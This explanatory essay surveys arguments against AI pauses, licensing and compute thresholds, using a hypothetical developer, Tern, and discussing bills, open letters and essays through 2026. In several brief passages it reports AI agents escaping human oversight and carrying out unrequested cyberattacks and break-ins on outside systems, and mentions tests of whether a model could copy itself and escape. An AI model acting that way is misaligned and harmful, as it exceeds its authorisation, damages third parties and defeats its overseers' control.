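# How critics from opposite directions attack AI pauses, licensing and compute thresholds

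## What are the proposals, and who are the three groups of critics?

Since 2023, people who worry that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe have pressed governments to adopt three kinds of rule. A moratorium, or pause, halts the development of AI systems above some level of capability or scale, either for a set time or until some condition is met. Licensing requires developers to get government permission before training or releasing certain models. A compute threshold applies a rule only to developers that use more than a set amount of computation to train a model. All three have drawn opposition from people who agree on little else, including scholars who study the harms AI does today, enthusiasts for faster progress, and many of the companies that build AI systems.

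### The case for acting before harm

All three proposals rest on the same argument. A sufficiently capable model might help an amateur make a biological weapon, or might escape its developer's control, and either event could kill a great many people. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons why a government should not wait for such an event. Dangerous abilities can appear in a model without anyone predicting or noticing them. Safeguards on a widely available model are hard to make reliable, so some users will get round them. Once someone steals or publishes a model's trained parameters, nobody can recall the copies. Fines and lawsuits come after the damage, which is too late if the damage is large enough. The paper therefore proposes rules for models that *could* have dangerous abilities, to apply before anyone knows whether they do.

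Opponents mostly attack that last step. *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (Arnold and Toner, 2024) quotes a Big Tech executive who wanted no regulation "until we see some meaningful harm that is actually happening". Even Anderljung and colleagues thought in 2023 that licensing existing models might burden developers more than the risk justified.

Supporters now argue that the evidence backs their warnings. In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its co-signatories wrote to the leaders of the US Senate about recent incidents in which AI models escaped human oversight and committed computer crimes. They concluded that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". The incidents are good evidence that control can fail but weaker evidence that a failure will kill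 people, and much of the disagreement is about how far the first supports the second.

### One developer under each rule

Tern is an imaginary company that, over the past three years, has earned $90 million and spent $2 billion on AI development. It is about to train a model using 3 × 10^26 operations. An operation is a single arithmetic step, usually a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A cluster of chips performing 10^19 operations per second would take most of a year to train the model.

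Under a moratorium, the training run does not start. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed a sweeping version in September 2026. Their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Licensing would follow the pause. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), a company like Tern would still need federal approval before deploying an advanced system. The bill would also permanently ban "artificial superintelligence", which its sponsors define broadly enough to cover any system that matches human cognitive performance across a wide range of tasks. If Tern's model fit that description, the agency would supervise its destruction. People who evade the ban could go to prison for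 up to 20 years.

Under a release licence, Tern could train the model freely but would need approval to put it on the market. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime of this kind in *The strongest AI bills yet*, and say it would in effect write into law what the Trump administration already does. Anderljung and colleagues compare such a licence to drug approval, which lets a company sell only properly tested drugs. After release, Tern would keep the licence only while it met the safety standards.

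They also see a case for requiring a licence before training, since thieves can steal an unreleased model and companies often use a new model internally before releasing it. To get that licence, Tern might have to show that it could protect the model from theft and had assessed the risks of the training run. Requiring a licence this early is less common in other industries, but there are precedents. In the United States, for example, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone may test it.

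A compute threshold determines who must obey a separate rule, such as a licence, a pause or a duty to publish documents. Thresholds are practical because a developer such as Tern knows roughly how much computation it is about to buy before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) therefore treats them as an initial filter. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives ease of use as the main reason the law includes thresholds, but concedes that they identify dangerous systems imperfectly.

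The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), since revised, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. The bill covers a company as soon as it begins training a model of that size. Every developer above the threshold must produce transparency reports and report safety incidents, as *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* explains. Tern has further duties as a "large" developer because over 36 months it has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. Once the law has been in force for a year, a company that becomes a large developer has 90 days to publish a plan for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks. It must then follow the plan and hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance. The bill defines catastrophic risks as those involving death or serious injury to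 more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Companies in the top tier, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must also undergo assessment by government-licensed verifiers.

If Tern trimmed its run to 9 × 10^25 operations, and had never trained anything larger, it would owe none of this.

### Three groups of critics

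*Near-term harms scholars* give priority to the harms AI causes now: discrimination, surveillance, miserable conditions for the workers who label data, and the growing power of a few companies. Arnold and Toner report that many of them regard talk of extinction as shoddy thinking or as a deliberate distraction from products already doing damage. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and began as a marketing phrase in a 1950s grant proposal. If that is right, a law about "advanced AI" would rely on the sellers' description of the product. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, another prominent member of the group, among researchers who question the motives behind claims about artificial general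 intelligence, a hypothetical system with abilities as broad as a person's, and the scientific standing of those claims.

These scholars want different things instead. Tran (2025), in *The Age of AI Anxiety — and the Hope of Democratic Resistance*, lists a wider consumer-protection mandate for the Federal Trade Commission, audits of hiring software for bias, and antitrust action against the largest firms. Such rules depend on how a system is used or on a firm's market power, so Tern's operation count would not matter. Other critics would find audits too accommodating. Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, call the search for responsible uses an untenable middle ground, and criticize the systems, the companies and the governments in thrall to them.

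*Accelerationists* believe that faster AI development is good in itself, or is the best route to health and wealth, so every year of delay leads to preventable deaths. The best-known statement of this view is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist, helped found an online movement for it called effective accelerationism. Arnold and Toner point out that Andreessen's manifesto lists both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" under the heading "The Enemy", which groups scholars of near-term harms with the people they accuse of hype. Tran describes accelerationist policy as minimal oversight plus voluntary industry standards, and includes in it a failed 2025 provision that would have stopped US states from regulating AI for ten years. Newspapers often called that provision an "AI moratorium", which is confusing because it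 would have paused state regulation rather than AI development. The usual legal term for a national law blocking state laws is *preemption*.

*Industry* means developers such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, their investors, and trade associations such as TechNet and Chamber of Progress. It worries about cost, delay, liability, and losing ground to competitors. According to Arnold and Toner, companies and investors publicly warn that safety rules will stifle innovation and hand leadership to China. Many would rather make voluntary commitments, or follow one mild national law instead of a different law in each state. Industry overlaps with accelerationism, most visibly in Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies. But a large developer may welcome a rule that it can afford and its smaller rivals cannot, while a sincere accelerationist has no reason to.

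### People and companies who fit badly

The three groups are a convenient simplification, and some of the most important participants don't fit neatly into one. Hugging Face's business depends on hosting open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, so it has an industry interest in how governments treat them. In 2021 it also hired Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known critique of large language models with Bender and Gebru.

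Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, endorsed a California transparency law, SB 53, that other major companies opposed, according to Tran. A year later it was circulating its own draft federal bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent. Current staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, speaking for themselves, endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill. According to the office of Rep. Whitesides, a California Democrat, more than 1,300 AI company employees, including chief executives, backed a July 2026 statement asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

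Tran classes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor as "skeptics", who reject both revolution and apocalypse. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, does oppose both utopian and dystopian visions, but its examples of "normal" technologies are electricity and the internet, so it doesn't dismiss AI as unimportant. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and human institutions to set the pace of change. They argue that some of the industry's fiercest critics share its chief executives' picture of an all-powerful superintelligence, and therefore put all their effort into slowing it down. They are equally critical of people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed. They accept that slowing down can provide useful time, but their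 priority is making society better able to absorb shocks.

Near-term harms scholars and safety researchers clash more openly in newspapers and legislatures than in journals. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, gathered 3,555 research papers from AI ethics and AI safety and had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field. They classed 95.4% as disengaged and only 32 papers as radically confrontational. A technical paper on fairness that never mentions catastrophe counts as disengaged, so the 95.4% figure mostly reflects papers that don't discuss the other field.

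### Regulatory capture

People with very different politics repeatedly make accusations of *regulatory capture* in this debate. Capture happens when a regulated firm or sector shapes the rules to serve itself, for example by shutting out rivals. American aviation is a standard example. From 1938, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which interstate routes and what they could charge. Over the next forty years, it did not admit a single new company to the main long-distance network, although dozens applied. When Congress moved to end the system in the 1970s, most of the established airlines fought to keep it. Nobody needed to bribe the board, because it had come to treat the health of the existing carriers as its job.

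Anderljung and colleagues accept that AI licensing could go the same way, because a regulator that understands the technology less well than the firms do will end up relying on them. Their remedies include independent expertise, staff rotation between roles, and a waiting period before former regulators may work for companies they oversaw. They also concede that regulation can strengthen incumbents even when the regulator has enough expertise. Critics can also point out that the paper's many contributors include employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although, according to a note, this does not mean their employers endorsed it.

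Capture is hard to establish from what people say, because a company that wants to keep out competitors and one that fears a disaster may ask for the same licence in the same words. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) similarly complained that factions across the whole debate speak in "coded language" with a subtext that lawmakers can easily miss. That is a good reason to look at what each organisation did when a particular text was under consideration.

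### What the public records can show

Two kinds of document are useful for this. Before a California legislative committee hears a bill, the committee's staff write a *committee analysis*, which explains the bill, sets out the main arguments and lists the organisations that have registered support or opposition. A *comment docket* is the public file of written submissions to an agency that has proposed a rule or asked for information. Section 553 of title 5 of the US Code normally requires US agencies to take such comments before they make a rule, and the July text of the FRONTIER Act would have applied that procedure to every regulation made under the Act. If Tern wanted the government to raise the threshold above the size of its next model, the regulator could do so only by regulation, so Tern would have a strong reason to argue its case in the docket, where rivals and critics could read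 it.

Both records have gaps. A committee's list gives each organisation's name and side, but often no reason. Each position also applies to only one version of the bill, so an organisation listed as an opponent in the spring may drop off the list in August because legislators have cut the clause it disliked. Dockets contain reasons, but only from people who knew about the deadline and had time to write, which favours anyone with a paid policy staff. A scholar who thinks the whole exercise is misconceived may never file, and readers can't tell from the docket alone whether that scholar objects or has no opinion.

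Private lobbying does not have to appear in either. Hashim recounts that Anthropic had been circulating its draft bill among lawmakers when Politico published a leaked copy in October 2026. Two months earlier, the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. It had still not released the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Small developers cannot usefully object to rules they have never seen, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the big companies had read the framework and open-source developers largely had not.

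## Why do opposed critics reject a pause on AI development?

The best-known call for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published that March. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks. Its founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to Fortune (2023). The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium.

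The signatories argued that labs were racing to build systems that not even their builders could understand, predict or reliably control. They asked whether society should let machines spread propaganda, automate fulfilling jobs, or develop nonhuman minds that might replace people, and said "unelected tech leaders" had no right to decide. During the six-month pause, labs and outside experts would write shared, independently audited safety protocols strict enough to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Governments would set up regulators, track large pools of computing power and establish liability for harm caused by AI. Other AI research could continue.

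The letter collected 31,810 signatures, but no leading lab announced a pause in response.

### The reply from authors the letter cited

The letter supported its claim about "profound risks" with a list of research that began with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell. The paper is about the environmental impact of large language models, the prejudices in their training data, and readers' tendency to find meaning in text that a program has assembled from statistical patterns. It does not predict that machines will take over. Its authors objected to this use of their work, and within days they published a joint reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded.

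According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the experts began by agreeing with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks and other ways to tell synthetic media from real media, which they had proposed in 2021. They also agreed that technology executives should not make decisions about AI alone, but added that academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money should not make them either.

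These critics described the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds" as "fearmongering and AI hype". They thought such language was itself harmful, because people who believe there is a mind behind the text trust it too readily and blame the system for harms instead of the company that built and sold it. They traced the letter's priorities to longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is among the most important moral tasks. They argued that it draws attention away from the exploitation of workers, the taking of other people's data, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

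They wanted the law to deal with those problems directly. Companies would have to disclose when media is synthetic, document their training data and model designs, and answer for what their products produce. Regulators would also act against exploitative labour practices. The people most affected, such as migrants under automated surveillance and workers who filter disturbing material, would have a say.

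The four objected to the idea that the only choice is how fast to move along a path companies have already chosen. They never argued that stopping for six months would do harm. Mitchell put the complaint about priorities more sharply in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

The reply is unfair to the letter in one respect. The letter raised propaganda and job losses, which are present harms or close to it, and asked for audits and liability as well as watermarks. But it did omit the conditions of data workers and the use of other people's writing and art. The reply's word "imagined" is also harder to defend now. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems show that developers can lose control of a system, whether or not it has anything like a mind.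 The reply's point about responsibility has held up better, because in each case a company had built the agent, and a company or a government tester had started it.

### Lost cures, China and rivals

Andreessen rejected a pause from the opposite direction. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, a June 2023 essay, he described AI as mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He argued that software doesn't want anything, so it is a category error to fear that it will decide to kill us. The real danger, in his view, is that China will dominate AI and the West will not. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October, called deaths that a blocked AI would have prevented "a form of murder".

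Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI will eventually prevent 10 million deaths a year, and that a six-month pause delays the whole benefit by six months. The pause would then result in 5 million additional deaths. Suppose also that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. The pause would prevent as many expected deaths as it causes if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by about 0.06 percentage points, or one chance in 1,600. So besides the lost cures, Andreessen's conclusion needs either the first essay's claim that the risk is close to zero or a reason to think that a pause would only postpone the catastrophe. The *Stochastic Parrots* statement also dismissed the extinction scenario, but it called the promised utopia a fantasy too, which conflicts with the assumption that AI will prevent 10 million deaths a year.

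AI researchers Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng argued against the letter in a joint broadcast in April 2023. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was willing to regulate products that reach the public but saw no point in regulating research and development. Ng thought only governments could realistically stop every team from building larger models, but that their intervention would be worse, because officials would be halting a technology they did not understand and harming competition. LeCun's name had briefly appeared on the letter. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, his signature was fake, as was Xi Jinping's, and the institute then began verifying new signatories.

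Business figures made similar points. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said a six-month pause would simply benefit China. Sam Altman of OpenAI complained that the letter lacked technical nuance and said his company was not training GPT-5 at the time.

Critics also suspected that OpenAI's rivals backed the pause to catch up. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, a post on the website of the software engineering professor Diomidis Spinellis, pointed out that the proposed ceiling was exactly at the level of OpenAI's own model, GPT-4. Everyone else could keep improving their models until they reached it, including companies whose staff had signed the letter. Elon Musk was the obvious suspect. He had signed, his foundation had been the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, and he incorporated a competing developer, xAI, in the same month that the letter appeared. But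 many signatories were academics with no product to protect, and Musk's motives have little bearing on whether a pause would have made anyone safer.

These practical objections are in tension. If nobody can enforce a pause, it will not hold OpenAI back for its rivals' benefit. A critic can hold both objections by assuming that conscientious developers would stop and others would not. That is a serious worry, but it supports better verification as much as it counts against pausing.

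### Defining and verifying a pause

Mitchell also told Reuters that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". The Future of Life Institute answered in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that the phrase meant models *larger* than GPT-4. It said that systems already on the market would stay there, most research would continue, and very few developers would have to change their plans.

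Size is easier to measure than power, but OpenAI had declined to publish GPT-4's size or the amount of computation used to train it, so a rival could not have known whether its next model exceeded the limit. Stating the limit as a number of operations would have avoided this problem, which is one reason later bills do so.

The letter included no method for verifying a pause. Its defenders can reply that training at this scale takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which outsiders could inspect, and the letter did call for governments to track computing power. But inspection needs cooperation from the country where the chips are. The reply therefore works much better against Ng's doubt that anyone could stop every team without government help than against Schmidt's worry about China.

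The definitional problem has changed since 2023. Several recent proposals would restrict *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, doubts that anyone could enforce such a ban without first settling what it covers. A developer might use a coding agent to tidy its training software, or let an agent run experiments and choose the best results, and it isn't obvious which should count. Lorica describes himself as cautious about new regulation and puts a low probability on catastrophe, but he thinks short delays for safety testing are a reasonable compromise.

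### From a pause to a wait

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter and more drastic demand, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. More than 134,000 people have signed. Applying the prohibition would not require comparing systems with GPT-4, but somebody would still have to judge when a project is heading toward a superintelligence that does not yet exist.

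The demand for public support partly addresses the complaint by Bender and her *Stochastic Parrots* co-authors about who decides. It does not address their complaint about hype, because the statement assumes that superintelligence is a real prospect. Earlier that year, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna had argued in their book *The AI Con* that people who promise an AI paradise and people who warn of an AI apocalypse are promoting versions of the same story.

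Employees of the AI companies were more cautious. Their July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,134 signatures on the day it appeared, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The statement asked for the US government's help in making a joint slowdown possible, but did not ask anyone to stop. The signatories reasoned that no company or country can risk slowing down alone, and that the means to slow down together do not exist yet.

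One signatory was Laura Weidinger, a research scientist at Google and the lead author of a widely cited 2021 survey of the social harms of language models. In a comment beside her name, she objected to a "mindless race" without assurances that the technology would serve the public interest. Her signature shows that someone can study present harms and also want a way to slow down, but she is one person and works for a developer, so it is weak evidence of what the field thinks.

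The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September and accused it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". A few days later Anthropic's chief executive proposed a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He agreed with the critics of the 2023 letter that a pause "made little sense back then", but for a different reason. He argued that the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so safety researchers could have done little with the extra months. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

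Amodei changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought another year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. He also stressed that pacing development did not mean halting it.

Like Andreessen, Amodei believes that AI could cure major diseases. He thinks it could cure most of them within five to ten years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Both men think delaying AI would mean more deaths from disease, but they disagree about what a delay would achieve.

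In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) repeated in November that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks companies can build AI safely. He then outlined a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, a limit on the speed of AI self-improvement, and measures to pace frontier development as a whole. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, describe the limit on self-improvement as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to develop the next one. Amodei also suggested giving the government authority to block training or releases.

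The wait restricts a company much less than a pause would. Under the 2023 letter, the imaginary company Tern could not have begun training a model more powerful than GPT-4. Under the 60- to 90-day rule, Tern could train the model, and the wait itself would not stop it from selling the model. Until the wait ended, Tern's engineers could not use the new model for research on its successor and would work with the older one instead.

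The amount of work Tern would lose would depend on how much better the new model is at AI research. If the model makes research 20 per cent faster, the company loses 15 days' work at the old pace during a 75-day wait. If it makes research three times as fast, the company loses 150 days' work during the same wait. The rule would therefore slow research most when self-improvement is strongest, as intended. It would do almost nothing about a dangerous model that is good at hacking but no help with research. It also requires an answer to Lorica's question about what counts as using a model to build the next one.

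The power to block training is more like a pause. If a government blocked training at every leading developer at once, it would be imposing a pause, even if Amodei prefers another term. Blocking a release is part of the argument over licences.

Anthropic has adopted a weaker version of a pause. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using a new frontier model in capabilities research. It also delayed preliminary training of its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei described as very substantial in a race where American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart.

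### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the November plan obvious "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying that assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", particularly when a lab sells only one family of models. Businesses that build many small custom models would have to pay repeatedly.

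A flat compliance cost burdens a small company more than a large one. But Amodei addressed his outline to frontier developers, so a law based on it would cover a firm that adapts a small model to sort invoices only if Congress drafted it very badly. The objection is also stronger against audits than against the waiting period, because the invoice firm is not using its model to build a more powerful one. VandeHei and Allen mention a different reply from safety advocates, that small downloadable models carry risks too. This reply creates a problem for Amodei's side, since a law that acted on it would cover the firms Sacks is worried about.

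Sacks had already offered an alternative in September, when he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down by themselves and stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He argued that product liability, rather than government approval, should keep them careful. He also thought the danger was overblown. He told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*), and he suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

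The July signatories would answer that telling each company to slow down alone ignores why none of them does. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a leading company can slow down briefly without a law, but not that it could do so for a year or that others would follow. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei's view that companies should remain liable under existing law while also facing new regulation, and that obeying the new rules should be no defence in court. A company seeking a licence for legal protection would be unlikely to ask for those terms.

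Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) describes Sacks's extensive investments in AI and accuses him of steering policy to the industry's benefit. His financial interests affect how much to trust his motives, but not whether his argument about fixed costs is sound.

Two months earlier, Dave Karpf, a critic with very different politics, had made much the same charge. Karpf studies politics and the internet and has long analyzed manifestos by technology executives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei was sincere and that commercial racing was dangerous, but argued that all of the September proposals would benefit Anthropic, which already does the testing it wants the government to require of others. He wrote that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic went public in November.

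Karpf's best argument is against relying on embedded evaluators, whom Amodei considers the key to verifying any slowdown. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, who have a government and the threat of enormous fines behind them. The evaluators would not. Karpf argues that evaluators who work at Anthropic for a fraction of its employees' pay will eventually apply for jobs there, and that if Anthropic's funders pay them properly, they are not independent. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after years of accounting fraud.

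His claim that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself is less fair. The September essay already called on governments to make other companies accept evaluators, and the November one proposed writing them into law. A legal requirement would still leave open who pays the evaluators, who appoints them, and whether they may later work for the company they inspected.

Sacks and Karpf both think Amodei is asking for rules that suit his own company. Sacks concludes that the government should stay out of approving AI models. Karpf wants stronger government intervention, and cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who has argued that the agency could already enforce the law against AI companies much more aggressively.

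Chinese critics called the September push a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Their reaction does not fit the simplest version of the 2023 objection, that any slowdown would help China. They had some grounds for suspicion, since Amodei wants to negotiate with China while keeping the export controls that limit its supply of chips. He relies on those controls to address the problem of a Chinese lead because, he admits, it will be hard to verify what an authoritarian state is doing.

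### The campaign against new data centres

In December 2025 more than 230 environmental groups asked Congress for a national moratorium on new data centres, the warehouses of computers where companies train and run AI models. They were concerned about electricity bills, water and the climate. Later that month Senator Sanders made the same demand. He said a halt would give democracy a chance to catch up and help ensure that the technology served everyone, not only the richest people on Earth.

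Some scholars of present harms have supported halting or restricting other technology, so they do not seem to object to halts as such. The AI Now Institute, a research group that focuses on corporate power, has published the *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* to help state and local governments stop, slow or restrict data-centre construction. *Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper subtitled "Can Language Models Be Too Big?", discusses environmental costs near the start. In June 2020, Gebru told the *New York Times* that police use of facial recognition should be banned for the time being.

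So they disagreed with the 2023 letter mainly about its reasons and who would set the terms. The evidence for this is limited, because AI Now does not speak for the four authors, and a ban on new data centres would still let companies train larger models in existing ones. Someone could also support such a ban to protect a town's water supply without having a view on whether OpenAI should train another model.

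A construction moratorium also avoids some of the practical objections to a pause. Officials do not have to decide how powerful a model is, and a large building with its own electricity substation is hard to hide. Companies could still build abroad, so the complaint about foreign competitors remains. Accelerationists have reason to reject this moratorium too, since Andreessen's argument about the harm of delay applies to anything that makes computing power scarce.

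Sanders has now asked for both kinds of halt, since his September 2026 bill with Casar would pause AI development itself. The two campaigns can have the same senator's support and use the same slogan, but they would want to lift a moratorium at different times because their reasons differ. A town that objects to its electricity bills may be satisfied when the developer pays for its own power station, but that won't satisfy a person who fears losing control of AI.

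## Why do they reject licences for AI developers?

In May 2023, two months after the pause letter, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate to require licences for companies like his own. He proposed a new federal body that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" (quoted in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer*, 2024) and could revoke those licences. He also wanted safety standards, including a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and audits by outside experts. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed a similar scheme soon afterwards.

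### What a licence would involve

Altman was speaking to a subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri. That September the two senators published their own framework, under which an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would have to test its models before release, manage their risks, look after its training data and report harmful incidents. The framework also called for people to be able to sue when an AI system harms them.

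Under Altman's proposal, the imaginary company Tern would have to apply for a licence because its model is so capable. Outside auditors would check the model against the agency's standards, and the agency could refuse the licence or withdraw it later. Under the senators' proposal, a ten-person company selling facial recognition to the police might have to apply too, so their licence covered some present harms that Altman's left out. Anderljung and colleagues, who made the fullest case for licensing that year, followed Altman in confining their proposal to frontier models.

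Blumenthal and Hawley returned in 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would ban the sale of any advanced system until it met safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The Department of Energy would run the testing programme, which could include deliberate attacks on a model to find its weaknesses. Congress would receive a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, and MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* lists licensing among the options for that plan. The senators were still pressing for a vote on the bill a year later, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

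### Falling training costs

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, part of AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that licensing would fail at its purpose. Training a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper, so more people can afford to do it. Malicious developers will not apply for a licence, so the government would have to monitor ever smaller data centres, in every country, for unlicensed training. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that licensing could delay the problem by a few years at most.

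Between 2012 and 2019, training an image classifier to a fixed standard became 44 times cheaper. At that rate, a model that costs $500 million to train would cost about $11 million seven years later. They also cite Falcon, then one of the best open models, which took 384 graphics chips and 60 days to train. They put the cost below $1 million. At the rental prices they give, training would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, so their estimate relies on a price near the bottom of the range, but thousands of companies could afford even the higher figure.

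However, if Amodei is right about the value of an extra year or two of safety research, a licence that only delays dangerous abilities by a few years would still do a lot of good. The cost argument works better against people who expect licensing to keep dangerous models scarce permanently. It is also stronger for models developed abroad, because a US licence would not stop a Chinese company from training a model and putting it online for Americans to download.

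Narayanan and Kapoor's other main argument is that licensing would lead to monoculture, or reliance on the same few models for everything. They reasoned that a licence would leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models, so thousands of products would run on the same ones and share the same flaws. Suppose that five employers each screen applicants with a different tool, and each tool wrongly rejects a good candidate one time in five. All five employers will reject her about once in 3,000 times if the tools' errors are independent, but one time in five if the employers share one tool.

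This harm is real, and scholars of present-day discrimination worry about it. But Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that thousands of apps already ran on GPT-3.5 without any licensing law. A licence would make monoculture worse only if it kept out developers who would otherwise have competed at the frontier, and training costs had already kept out most developers. A licence for the largest models also wouldn't stop anyone from building a hiring tool on a smaller one.

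### Concentrated power

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, thought licensing would be most dangerous if its supporters were right about AI. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, answered Anderljung and colleagues directly, with an argument that comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can make a general-purpose model safe for every use, just as nobody can make a pen that is unable to write a threat.
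2. A regulator that insists on safe models will therefore allow the public to use them only through restricted services such as ChatGPT.
3. Staff of the licensed companies will still have the full models, which are far more powerful, and will use them to build better ones.
4. If AI becomes as powerful as supporters of licensing expect, a few companies could become stronger than any state.
5. So licensing could destroy the society it is meant to protect.

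Howard also feared the licensing board. He wrote that it might become the most powerful group in the world if it decided who could build the most powerful technology on the planet.

When Howard wrote, OpenAI was already keeping GPT-4 behind a restricted service, though no law required it to. A licence would add a legal barrier for anyone who wanted to publish an equally capable model, so the main disagreement is over whether publishing one would help defenders more than attackers. Howard believed it would, because most people are not malicious and open-source software has benefited from many people looking for faults. Anderljung and colleagues were more worried that nobody can withdraw a model once it is published.

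He also thought control would fail because companies with $100 million to spend could train their own models, thieves could copy existing ones, and volunteers could pool the graphics cards in their gaming computers. That would make a few companies less likely to keep their monopoly, although Howard could reply that ordinary people would still be left out.

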